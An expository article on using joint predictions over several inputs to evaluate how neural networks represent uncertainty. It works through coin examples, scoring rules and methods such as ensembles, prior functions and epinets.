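# Joint Predictions over Several Inputs as a Test of Neural-Network Uncertainty

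## Marginal and joint predictions

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each possible label. A joint prediction covers several inputs and assigns a probability to every combination of their labels. For ten photographs with two possible labels each, that makes 1,024 combinations. Unlike separate probabilities for each input, a joint prediction shows whether learning the label of one input should change the prediction for another. In a series of papers that began in 2021, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used joint predictions as a test of how well neural networks represent uncertainty. Researchers have since disagreed about how much the test adds to older ones and how to run it.

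The last layer of a classifier produces one score per label, of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$ in a network with weights $\theta$, then label $y$ gets

$$\hat P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f_\theta(x)_y\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f_\theta(x)_{y'}\big)}.$$

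A softmax function converts a network's scores into probabilities. Scores of 2 and 0 for two labels, for instance, become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. This output is a marginal prediction, because it concerns a single input. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the weakness of marginal predictions with a drawing that could pass for a rabbit or a duck. A network could give each label a probability of 0.5 in either of two cases. People may split evenly over the drawing, in which case more training would not change the probabilities. Or people may all agree about it, but the training data held too few similar drawings to show which animal they see.

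More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the labels. The rabbit-duck problem is general. As *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) states, marginal predictions cannot uniquely distinguish a model's confusion from ambiguity in the input.

### Two coins

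In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues reduce the matter to two coins. The first is fair, and the observer knows it. The second always lands the same way, but the observer has never seen a toss and considers "always heads" and "always tails" equally likely. For a single flip, the right prediction is 0.5 for either coin. For two flips of the same coin, the right predictions differ:

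| First flip, second flip | Fair coin | Coin that always lands the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each column also shows what the observer would learn from one flip. The probability of heads on the second flip after heads on the first is the "heads, heads" entry divided by the total probability of heads on the first flip. For the fair coin this is 0.5/2 divided by 0.5, or 0.5, so the observer learns nothing from the first flip. For the other coin it is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the observer becomes certain of the second flip. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should therefore toss the other coin first, keep it if it lands heads, and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. The marginal predictions give no reason to choose this plan, because they are 0.5 for both coins.

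Different definitions of epistemic uncertainty give different answers for the second coin. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed an unknown probability down to either 0 or 1. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how strongly the plausible models disagree would say it is at its maximum. Those who measure it by how many models remain plausible would say it is close to zero, since only two are left. Those who measure it by how much training data lies near the input could not answer without a description of the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the problem to the use of two terms for many distinct quantities.

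Joint predictions avoid much of this dispute. These researchers could all accept the same two-flip table, whatever they call the second coin's uncertainty, and actual flips can check it. Disputes about misfit are harder to avoid. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error will remain no matter how much data they collect, though a more flexible model would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues report that one school counts this error as aleatoric and another does not. Whether more data would help depends on the class of models being considered, and joint predictions have the same limitation.

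### Products and mixtures

A conventional network supplies no joint prediction of its own. The obvious way to make one is to multiply its marginal predictions. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$, the product of marginals is

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_t)\big)_{y_t}.$$

The order of a prediction is the number $\tau$ of labels predicted together, and a marginal prediction has order 1. For either coin, multiplying the marginal predictions for two flips gives 0.25 in every cell of the two-flip table. That is correct for the fair coin and badly wrong for the other. Multiplication treats the labels as independent, so learning the first label doesn't change the prediction for the second.

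The remedy is to work with several plausible functions in place of one. Let the network take a second input $z$, which selects a function, and let $P_Z$ give the probability of each choice. The mixture formula in *Epistemic Neural Networks* is then

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \int P_Z(dz) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_t, z)\big)_{y_t}.$$

The joint prediction comes from multiplying each function's probabilities across the inputs, then averaging the products over all the functions. The order matters because averaging first and then multiplying would give the product of the marginal predictions instead. Every input in the batch must also share the same $z$, called the epistemic index.

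For the second coin, $z$ needs only two values. One function gives heads probability 1, so its product puts all the probability on "heads, heads", while the other function's product puts it all on "tails, tails". The average of the two products is the right-hand column of the table. For the fair coin, the function does not vary with $z$, so the mixture equals the product of marginals. With real networks, the plausible functions might be the members of an ensemble (a set of separately trained networks) or come from an epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) gives a version of the formula for numerical outcomes, in a method for choosing candidate molecules in batches.

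The choice of a mixture has a deeper justification than convenience. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its probability unchanged. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed ones. In the form that Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, use, there is a hidden quantity $\theta$ with a probability distribution $\mu$ such that

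$$P(y_1, y_2, \dots) = \int \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid \theta)\, \mu(d\theta).$$

Assuming that the order of the observations does not matter implies a mixture formula. In classification, each observation is an input and its label, and the formula's hidden quantity is the function that links inputs to labels.

The theorem also explains how labels can be independent and dependent at once. Let $\theta$ now be a coin's probability of heads. For someone who knows $\theta$, two heads have probability $\theta^2$, and the flips are independent. Someone who does not know it must average over the possibilities:

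$$P(\text{heads, heads}) = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the product of the marginals. The second is the variance of the unknown probability $\theta$, which equals the covariance between the two flips. This variance is zero for the fair coin and 0.25 for the coin that always lands the same way, where it raises the probability of two heads from 0.25 to 0.5. The first flip has no physical effect on the second, but it is evidence about $\theta$, which is the second flip's probability of heads.

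Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, make the same point with two observers of a coin. One is sure that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3. The other thinks that it always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both assign probability 1/3 to tails on the next toss, but the first assigns probability 1/59,049 to ten tails in a row, while the second assigns 1/3.

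The same separation works for numerical labels. Suppose an unknown average has variance 4 given the data so far, and measurement noise has variance 5. A prediction of one measurement has variance 9, and the two parts cannot be recovered from that total. A prediction of the mean of a very long run of measurements has variance close to 4, because averaging removes most of the noise but leaves the uncertainty about the unknown average. Mittal and colleagues generalize this example to show that multi-step predictions can separate the two sources of uncertainty, while one-step predictions cannot.

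De Finetti's theorem has conditions that neural networks can violate. It holds for infinite exchangeable sequences, and for finite ones that could in principle be extended to them. If we draw two balls without replacement from an urn with one red ball and one black, the draws are exchangeable, but the second ball is always the opposite color of the first. No mixture of identical independent draws can produce that, since the variance in the formula above would have to be negative. Networks that predict labels one after another may also fail to make exchangeable predictions. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states this condition for transformers, the networks behind language models: de Finetti's representation applies to them only if their predictions are exchangeable.

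### Disagreement at a single input

Researchers who have a set of plausible functions often skip the joint prediction and measure how much the functions disagree at each input. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating ensembles, treats the diversity of the members' predictions at an input as epistemic uncertainty and has each member estimate the aleatoric uncertainty. It compares aleatoric uncertainty to several doctors who all find a case too unclear to diagnose, and epistemic uncertainty to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

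The usual measure of disagreement takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(\cdot \mid x)\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p_m(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$ out of $M$, and $H$ is Shannon entropy, which is largest for even odds and zero for certainty. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the posterior*, compute this quantity from ensembles of image classifiers. (Their "joint distribution" is over two measures of uncertainty at the same input. It has nothing to do with labels across inputs.)

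This measure distinguishes the two coins. It is 0 nats for the fair coin and 0.69 nats for the other, where a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. The coins are an easy case because every flip has the same input. When inputs differ, as real ones do, it matters whether the functions err together.

Take two ensembles, each with two members, and two different inputs whose label is either 0 or 1. In ensemble A one member gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 on both inputs, and the other member gives it 0.1 on both. In ensemble B one member gives 0.9 on the first input and 0.1 on the second, and the other member does the reverse. The marginal prediction is 0.5 at each input in both ensembles. The disagreement is also the same everywhere, 0.69 minus 0.33, or about 0.37 nats. Yet the joint predictions are far apart:

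| Labels of the two inputs | Ensemble A | Ensemble B | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The top row follows from the mixture formula, which gives (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/2 = 0.41 for ensemble A and (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/2 = 0.09 for ensemble B. If the first label is 1, the predicted probability that the second is also 1 rises to 0.82 in ensemble A and falls to 0.18 in ensemble B. Ensemble A would suit two photographs of the same unfamiliar animal, while ensemble B would suit two suspects in a theft that one person committed.

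As with the variance formula for the coins, the covariance between the two labels equals the covariance between the probabilities at the two inputs across the plausible functions. It is +0.16 for ensemble A and −0.16 for ensemble B. Disagreement at one input depends only on how the functions vary at that input. That variation is identical in all four cases, so measuring it more precisely would not distinguish the ensembles.

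*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that, even at one input, the measure with finite data only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited further data would remove, and that the estimate can be highly inaccurate. An ensemble gets a disagreement score even if its members disagree for poor reasons.

### What correlated errors cost

The difference between ensembles A and B becomes expensive once someone relies on many predictions together. Suppose a model makes $n$ predictions, each wrong with probability $p$, and the errors on any two inputs have correlation $\rho$. Each error contributes a variance of $p(1-p)$, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs contributes a covariance of $\rho p(1-p)$. The variance of the error count is therefore

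$$\mathrm{Var} = np(1-p)\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

With 100 predictions and a 10% error rate, the expected number of errors is ten, whatever the correlation between them. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 3, and a batch with twenty errors would be rare. Even a pairwise correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 9.9, which puts twenty errors only about one standard deviation above the mean.

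One such process, which yields exactly this correlation, has an error rate that varies from batch to batch around its 10% average, following a beta distribution (a standard distribution for unknown probabilities) with parameters 0.9 and 8.1. Nearly one batch in ten then has no errors, compared with about three in 100,000 if errors were independent. Roughly one batch in twenty has thirty or more errors.

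Larger batches barely reduce the problem. With 10,000 independent predictions, the standard deviation of the error rate falls to 0.3 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.1, it is still about 9.5 points, only slightly lower than with 100 predictions.

Measured correlations vary widely between settings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined tests of language models whose questions come in related groups. One reading test, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of a model's average score on it was 1.34 points when correlation within passages was included and 0.44 when it was ignored, a ratio of about three. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which poses 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. By the formula above, with groups of ten, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on the same problem. On another reading test, RACE-H,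 the ratio was only 1.10. These correlations partly reflect differences in difficulty among passages and problems, so they are evidence about the error from assuming independence more than about any model's uncertainty.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found a setting where errors on different test images are nearly independent. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, changing only the random seed. After 64 passes through the training data, test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.149%, close to the 0.145% that independent errors would produce. After only 4 passes, the standard deviation was 0.56%, compared with 0.22% for independent errors. On a test set of 10,000 images, an average correlation of about 0.0005 between errors on different images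 is enough to produce this larger gap.

The near-independence also weakened when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied between runs by 0.034% on ordinary test images and by 0.257% on sketches. However, all the runs in each experiment used the same training data, and a mistake that every run makes adds nothing to the variation between runs. These figures therefore include shared error from randomness in training but not from gaps in the data.

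### Scoring a joint prediction

The standard score for a marginal prediction is the log loss, or cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the label that occurred. Joint log loss applies the same rule to a combination of labels,

$$-\ln \hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau).$$

The joint log loss is the sum of the individual log losses when the joint prediction is a product of marginals, but it can be much lower or higher than that sum when the prediction is a mixture.

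Suppose a coin lands the same way ten times in a row. The fair-coin model assigns that sequence a probability of one in 1,024, for a joint log loss of 6.93 nats. The model of a coin that always lands the same way assigns it a probability of 0.5, for a joint loss of 0.69 nats. Both models' marginal predictions have a loss of 0.69 nats on any single flip, but their joint losses differ by 6.24 nats, a factor of 512 in probability.

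The score penalizes a model even more for predicting dependence that doesn't exist. If one of the ten flips had come out differently, the fair-coin model's loss would still have been 6.93 nats, but the other model would have given the sequence probability zero, and its loss would have been infinite.

Mittal and colleagues show in general that when a model's predictions match the process that generates the data, the average gap from switching to the product of marginals equals the sum of the mutual information between each label and the labels before it. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the coin that always lands the same way, the first flip contributes nothing because no flips precede it, and each of the other nine has 0.69 nats of mutual information with the flips before it. These sum to the 6.24 nats above.

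Many papers instead report a joint KL loss, which is the expected joint log loss minus the expected loss of a reference prediction. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Papers use two references, sometimes under the same symbol. *The Neural Testbed* and its sequel, *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022), by Osband, Wen and colleagues, use the true label process, which is what a forecaster would predict if they knew exactly how the labels arise. Wen and colleagues use the posterior predictive, the prediction an ideal Bayesian reasoner would make from the prior and the training data.

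For ten flips of the coin that always lands the same way, with no earlier flips to learn from, the choice has this effect (in nats):

| Model | Joint log loss | KL loss against the true process | KL loss against the posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.24 |
| Always lands the same way | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The true process gives the observed sequence probability 1, so subtracting its loss changes nothing. The ideal reasoner does not know which way the coin lands, so it loses 0.69 nats. A perfect model scores zero against the posterior predictive but generally scores above zero against the true process, because even ideal reasoning from limited data leaves some uncertainty. Osband and colleagues note that the posterior predictive also attains the minimum score against the true process, so the same model is best under both versions.

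They also rank all other models identically, since the two references differ by an amount that does not depend on the model. But the ratio between two models' losses does depend on the reference. In the table, the fair-coin model's loss is ten times the other model's under one reference and infinitely many times under the other reference, so a claim that some method halves the joint KL loss means little until the reader knows which reference the paper used.

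Computing either version requires knowing the reference. Osband and colleagues can do this in *The Neural Testbed* because they generate the data artificially. They draw a random labelling process, train a model on examples from it, and draw groups of test inputs with their labels. They then average the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of each group's labels and the model's. With real photographs or medical records, nobody knows the true process, and exact Bayesian inference is infeasible for all but very small networks. Wen and colleagues therefore treat their KL loss as a tool for proving theorems about decisions, and the joint log loss as the way to score real data.

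## How a network is made to give joint predictions

Nearly every method of making joint predictions follows the same procedure, and the methods differ mainly in where their plausible functions come from. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues estimate the probability of a combination of labels in three steps:

1. Draw one function at random from those that the model treats as plausible.
2. Apply it to every input in the batch, and multiply the probabilities that it gives to the labels.
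3. Repeat with new draws, and average the products.

This is the mixture formula with an average over $M$ draws in place of the integral. Osband and colleagues use 1,000 draws. Scoring a known set of labels takes only one product per draw, so the program doesn't have to compute the probability of every possible combination of labels.

Some uses need the probability of every combination of labels. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) chose batches of images for people to label. This required the entropy of the joint prediction, which is a sum over all combinations. With ten possible labels, four images have 10,000 combinations. The researchers computed the sum exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch and estimated it from 10,000 random samples after that.

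Too few draws make a model look worse on average than it is. The average of the products is correct in expectation for any number of draws $M$, but its logarithm is not, because an underestimate of the probability raises the log loss by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues found that the joint log loss of their models was still improving beyond 1,000 draws.

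### Why the draw must be shared

All the inputs in a batch have to go through the same function before the program draws another. Let $p_z$ stand for the probabilities from the function that index $z$ selects. If the program draws a new function for each input, the draws are independent, and the expected product becomes a product of expectations:

$$E\Big[\prod_{t} p_{z_t}(y_t \mid x_t)\Big] = \prod_{t} E\big[p_{z}(y_t \mid x_t)\big].$$

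The right-hand side is the product of marginals. In ensemble A from the previous section, one member gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 on both inputs and the other gives it 0.1 on both. With a shared draw, the probability that both labels are 1 is 0.41. Separate draws give four equally likely pairings of members, with products of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The average is 0.25, which is lower because separate draws remove the correlation between the two labels.

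This mistake is easiest to make with dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units. The pattern of units switched off is called a mask, and each mask gives a different function. Standard software picks a new mask for every input, which is fine for ordinary training but turns a joint prediction into a product of marginals. Kirsch and colleagues kept the masks the same across inputs when they computed joint probabilities. They let the masks vary when they scored images one at a time, because the extra noise usually helped. The expected marginal predictions are the same either way, so no test on single inputs would reveal the error.

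### Where the functions come from

The main methods differ in what a program draws and in what the draws cost:

| Method | One draw | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | One of $M$ separately trained networks | $M$ times the training, storage and prediction |
| Dropout | One mask | One pass through the network per mask |
| Bayes by Backprop | One value for every weight | About twice the parameters, and one pass per draw |
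| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | One saved snapshot of the weights | A very long training run, and one pass per snapshot |
| Linear hypermodel | One index, from which the program computes all the weights | Many times the parameters, and one pass per draw |
| Gaussian process or Laplace | Scores for the whole batch at once | Large matrices, and a covariance for every pair of inputs |

A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Each trained network is called a particle. The particles differ only because a neural network can fit the same data in many ways. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that this variety can disappear. For example, a linear regression with a standard penalty on large weights has exactly one best fit, so every particle ends up identical and the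 ensemble shows no uncertainty, however little data it is trained on.

A small ensemble can also have too few particles to cover the possible combinations of labels, and this problem grows with the order of the prediction. Suppose there are ten inputs with two possible labels each, and ten particles that each give probability 0.99 to their preferred label on every input. On each input, five particles prefer one label and five prefer the other, so the marginal predictions are all 0.5. Of the 1,024 combinations of labels, only 56 are within two labels of any one particle's preferred combination, so at most 560 are that close to at least one of the ten particles. The remaining combinations, of which there are at least 464, differ from every particle's preference on three or more labels. The ensemble gives each of these a probability of at most 0.99⁷ × 0.01³, or just under one in a million, so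 its joint log loss is at least 13.9 nats if one of them occurs. The product of marginals would have a loss of only 6.9 nats. An ensemble with too few particles can therefore do much worse than a model that ignores dependence.

Adding particles helps only if they differ from one another. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues found that the gain from using more than ten ordinary particles was within the margin of error.

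Dropout takes little compute to train, but the spread of functions it produces can have little to do with the amount of data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that repeating the whole training set any number of times leaves dropout's distribution over functions unchanged, because training minimizes the average loss, which the copies don't affect. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who treated the copies as new observations would become more certain. The paper acknowledges that the example is somewhat contrived, and later versions of dropout adjust the dropout rate to the data, though without a guarantee of how close they come to exact inference.

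Bayes by Backprop is a variational method, meaning it picks the best approximation to the posterior from a convenient family of distributions. It replaces each weight with a bell curve and trains the curve's center and width. The training loss rewards a good fit to the data and penalizes distributions that are far from the prior. The usual version treats the weights as independent, so it needs only two numbers per weight but cannot represent weights whose errors offset each other.

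Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, adds random noise to every training step. With suitable noise and step sizes, the weights keep moving and spend time in each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Snapshots of the weights saved along the way then serve as draws from the posterior. Researchers use this method as a reference because it can recover the exact posterior with unlimited computing. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues ran it for 500,000 batches, discarded the first 100,000 and saved every thousthandth set of weights after that, which gave 400 snapshots. Even for very small networks, this took too much computation to repeat in their experiments on sequential decisions.

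A hypermodel generates the weights of another network from a random index. *Hypermodels for Exploration* (2020) describes a linear version,

$$\theta(z) = a + Bz,$$

where $z$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers, $a$ is a list of average weights and $B$ is a matrix that spreads the weights around it. An ensemble is a special case in which the index picks out one column of a matrix of weights. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and two outputs, like those in the Testbed, has 2,802 weights and biases. An index of seven numbers raises the total to 22,416 parameters, yet lets the weights vary in only seven directions. Letting them vary in every direction would take nearly 7.9 million.

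### Methods with an explicit covariance

Gaussian-process and Laplace methods calculate how the scores at different inputs vary together. For a Gaussian process with a learned kernel, the researcher trains an ordinary network and takes its last hidden layer as a list of features for each input. If the rows of $\Phi$ hold the features of the training inputs, the rows of $\Phi_*$ hold those of the test inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, the test scores have covariance

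$$\Sigma = \sigma^2\,\Phi_*\big(\sigma^2 I + \Phi^\top\Phi\big)^{-1}\Phi_*^\top.$$

The program draws the scores for the whole batch from a Gaussian with this covariance, centered on the network's own scores. It then applies the softmax, multiplies and averages as before.

Suppose there is only one feature, $\sigma^2$ is 1, and the squares of the feature over the training inputs sum to 3. The uncertain weight on that feature then has variance 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If two test inputs both have a feature value of 2, each score has variance 2² × 0.25 = 1, and the covariance between the scores is also 1. If the second input's feature value were −2, both variances would still be 1, but the covariance would be −1. The sign of the covariance depends on the features, so a network that gives two inputs feature values with the wrong relative signs will also get the dependence between their scores wrong.

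A Laplace method starts from the trained weights and measures how sharply the loss rises around them. The data leave the weights uncertain in directions where the loss barely rises. The method represents this uncertainty as a Gaussian over the weights with covariance $S$. If $J(x)$ contains the rate at which each score at $x$ changes with each weight, the covariance between the scores at $x$ and $x'$ is approximately $J(x)\,S\,J(x')^\top$. Researchers usually approximate $S$, because the exact matrix has a row and a column for every weight in the network.

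### Prior functions and bootstrapping

Ordinary ensembles depend on random starting weights for their disagreement. Prior functions give them a more deliberate source. A prior function is a fixed random network added to a trainable one. To make an ensemble in the way that Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer propose, a program does the following for each particle $k$:

1. Choose random starting weights for a trainable network $f_k$.
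2. Make a perturbed copy of the training data.
3. Draw a random network $p_k$ and freeze it.
4. Train $f_k$ until the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits the perturbed data.
5. Use the sum for predictions.

Where there are many training examples, $f_k$ has to cancel whatever $p_k$ adds, so the particles agree. Far from the data, $f_k$ doesn't have to cancel $p_k$, so the particles keep much of their original disagreement. Perturbing or bootstrapping the data accounts for another kind of uncertainty, which arises because the observed labels could have been different.

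A one-number example shows why both parts matter. An unknown number $\theta$ has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and a single measurement $y$ of it has noise variance 1. The exact posterior has mean $y/2$ and variance 1/2. To make one particle, draw $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, add fresh noise of variance 1 to the measurement to get $\tilde y$, and find the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$(\tilde y - \theta)^2 + (\tilde\theta - \theta)^2.$$

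The answer is $(\tilde y + \tilde\theta)/2$. Over many particles it has mean $y/2$ and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, which match the exact posterior. Removing either the noise on the measurement or the draw from the prior would reduce the variance to 1/4. Removing both would reduce it to zero, as with the ordinary ensemble in linear regression. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that the recipe gives exact posterior samples for any linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

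Whether bootstrapping is worthwhile depends on the data. With $n$ measurements of the same number, the correct variance is $1/(n+1)$, but the prior draw contributes only $1/(n+1)^2$. After nine measurements, that is 0.01 of the required 0.10. Drawing $\tilde\theta$ from a prior with ten times the variance would make up the difference without perturbing the data. But no single prior variance works when there are two unknowns and the data are more informative about one of them. With one measurement of the first number and nine of the second, the first needs a prior variance of 2 and the second a variance of 10. The best compromise is 6, which still leaves a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.29 nats from the exact posterior.

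Dwaracherla and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that an ensemble for linear regression has prior functions but no bootstrapping, and that its average prediction is correct. Its expected divergence from the exact posterior is then at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i},$$

where $T$ is the number of training examples, $\gamma_i$ is the ratio of signal to noise in direction $i$, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average ratio over all $d$ directions. The bound is zero when the ratios are equal, and gives 0.29 nats for the two unknown numbers.

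For classification, Dwaracherla and colleagues bootstrap by perturbing the weight of each example in the training loss. In one version, a coin toss for each particle and example either removes the example or counts it twice, and the result stays fixed throughout training. They compared ensembles without prior functions or bootstrapping, with prior functions alone, and with both. On artificial problems with 100-dimensional inputs, the marginal predictions of all three were about equally good, but prior functions clearly improved the joint predictions. Adding bootstrapping brought no further improvement when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem separately, but it helped when they had to use the same settings for all problems.

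The theory also predicted that bootstrapping would help most when some inputs have noisier labels than others. To test this, the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels in one class. Bootstrapping then improved the joint predictions even with good tuning, while the marginal predictions did not change significantly. It also helped on CIFAR-10 photographs with unevenly corrupted labels, where prior functions alone had almost no effect. But on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, dropping half of the examples made ensembles of ten particles worse. With accurate labels and few particles, the harm from losing data outweighed the benefit of extra variety.

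Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favorable account of ordinary ensembles. They trained a deep ensemble on each of many reweighted versions of the same data, which let them split the usual disagreement measure into a part due to random seeds and a part due to the data. Across several classification tasks, most of the disagreement came from the seeds, and an ordinary ensemble captures that part. Their smooth reweighting kept every example in each network's training data, which avoided the loss of data that hurt the CIFAR-10 ensembles.

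The two papers are compatible. Jain and Bates measured disagreement at one input at a time, and the same amount of disagreement can occur with positive or negative dependence between inputs. They also compared two parts of a bootstrap estimate without prior functions. Their result is a reason to expect little from resampling on those tasks, but it doesn't show whether the particles vary together in the right way or what prior functions would add.

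### The epinet

Ensembles with prior functions still require many networks. The epinet, which Osband and colleagues introduced in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, is a small network that takes over the job of generating variety for one large network. The complete model is

$$f_\theta(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu_\zeta(x)}_{\text{base}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L_\eta\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],z\big)}_{\text{learnable}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],z\big)}_{\text{fixed prior}}.$$

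The base network $\mu_\zeta$ is an ordinary classifier with weights $\zeta$, and $\phi_\zeta(x)$ is a set of features taken from inside it, usually from its last hidden layer. The epistemic index $z$ is a list of $D_Z$ independent standard normal numbers. The learnable part has its own weights $\eta$, while the prior part has random weights that never change. Each of the three parts outputs one score per label, and the program adds the three scores for each label before applying the softmax.

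The symbol sg marks a stop-gradient, which means that the features are treated as constants when training computes changes to the epinet. The base network therefore learns from its own contribution to the scores but does not adjust its features to suit the epinet. Osband and colleagues adopted this because it led more reliably to good predictions on new data.

The learnable part has the form

$$\sigma^L_\eta(\tilde x,z) = \mathrm{mlp}_\eta([\tilde x,z])^\top z,$$

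where $\tilde x$ stands for the features and mlp for a small standard network. For ImageNet, with 1,000 labels and an index of 30 numbers, the small network outputs 30,000 values, and multiplying by $z$ combines them into 1,000 scores. In the simplest design, the prior part is a group of $D_Z$ small random networks, whose outputs the program multiplies by the corresponding numbers in $z$ and adds up. With both parts in this form, an index of zero gives back the base network's prediction, and any other index shifts the predictions at all inputs in a coordinated way.

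In the ImageNet version, the prior also includes 30 small random networks that take the image itself as input. A prior that depended only on the base network's features could not distinguish two images with the same features.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples, and draw several values of $z$.
2. For each value, compute the scores $f_\theta(x,z)$ and the ordinary log loss on every example.
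3. Average the losses, and add a penalty on large weights.
4. Update $\zeta$ and $\eta$, or only $\eta$ if the base network is already trained.

On the Testbed's artificial problems, Osband and colleagues trained the base network and the epinet together. On ImageNet, they froze a network already trained for 90 passes through the data and trained the epinet for nine more passes, with five draws of $z$ per step.

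Prediction takes little compute because the base network processes each input only once, and the program can reuse the resulting scores and features for every draw of $z$. On ImageNet, even a thousand draws accounted for less than half of the total operations. An ensemble would need a complete pass through a large network for each particle.

### Why a marginal loss can be enough

The training loop scores one label at a time, not combinations of labels. On its own, this loss does not encourage predictions to vary with $z$. Since the log loss is convex in the scores, replacing the functions for different values of $z$ with their average could only lower it. An epinet with neither a prior part nor perturbed data would therefore tend to vary less with $z$ as training went on.

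For each $z$, the fixed prior adds a different random function, and the learnable part must fit the data on top of it. The learnable part cancels the prior where the data determine the answer, so predictions for different indices converge there, but some of the prior remains elsewhere. Because the learnable part is smooth, cancelling the prior at one input also tends to cancel it at similar inputs, and whatever remains at similar inputs tends to be similar. Training can therefore produce dependence between labels even though the loss covers only single labels.

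Osband and colleagues prove that the method can work perfectly in one case. Let the labels be $y_i = \nu_*^\top x_i + \epsilon_i$, where the unknown weights $\nu_*$ have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and the noise $\epsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The epinet is linear too:

$$f(x,z) = \zeta^\top x + z^\top \eta x + \sigma_0 z^\top P_0 x.$$

Each column of the fixed matrix $P_0$ is a random unit vector, and each training example also gets its own random unit vector $c_i$. Training minimizes the squared error against the perturbed label $y_i + \sigma c_i^\top z$, with a penalty of $\sigma^2/(N\sigma_0^2)$ on the squared weights, where $N$ is the number of examples. By the theorem, the distribution of $f(\cdot,z)$ converges to the exact posterior distribution of the true function as $D_Z$ grows.

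In the proof, the base part equals the posterior mean for any index size. The covariance of the spread is correct except for error terms containing products such as $c_i^\top c_j$ for different examples. These products shrink toward zero as the index grows, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Their typical size is $1/\sqrt{D_Z}$, which is about 0.35 for the 8-number index in the Testbed experiments and 0.18 for the 30-number index on ImageNet. An index of finite size therefore links unrelated examples. If the index is shorter than the list of inputs, a linear epinet has no uncertainty about some weighted combinations of its predictions.

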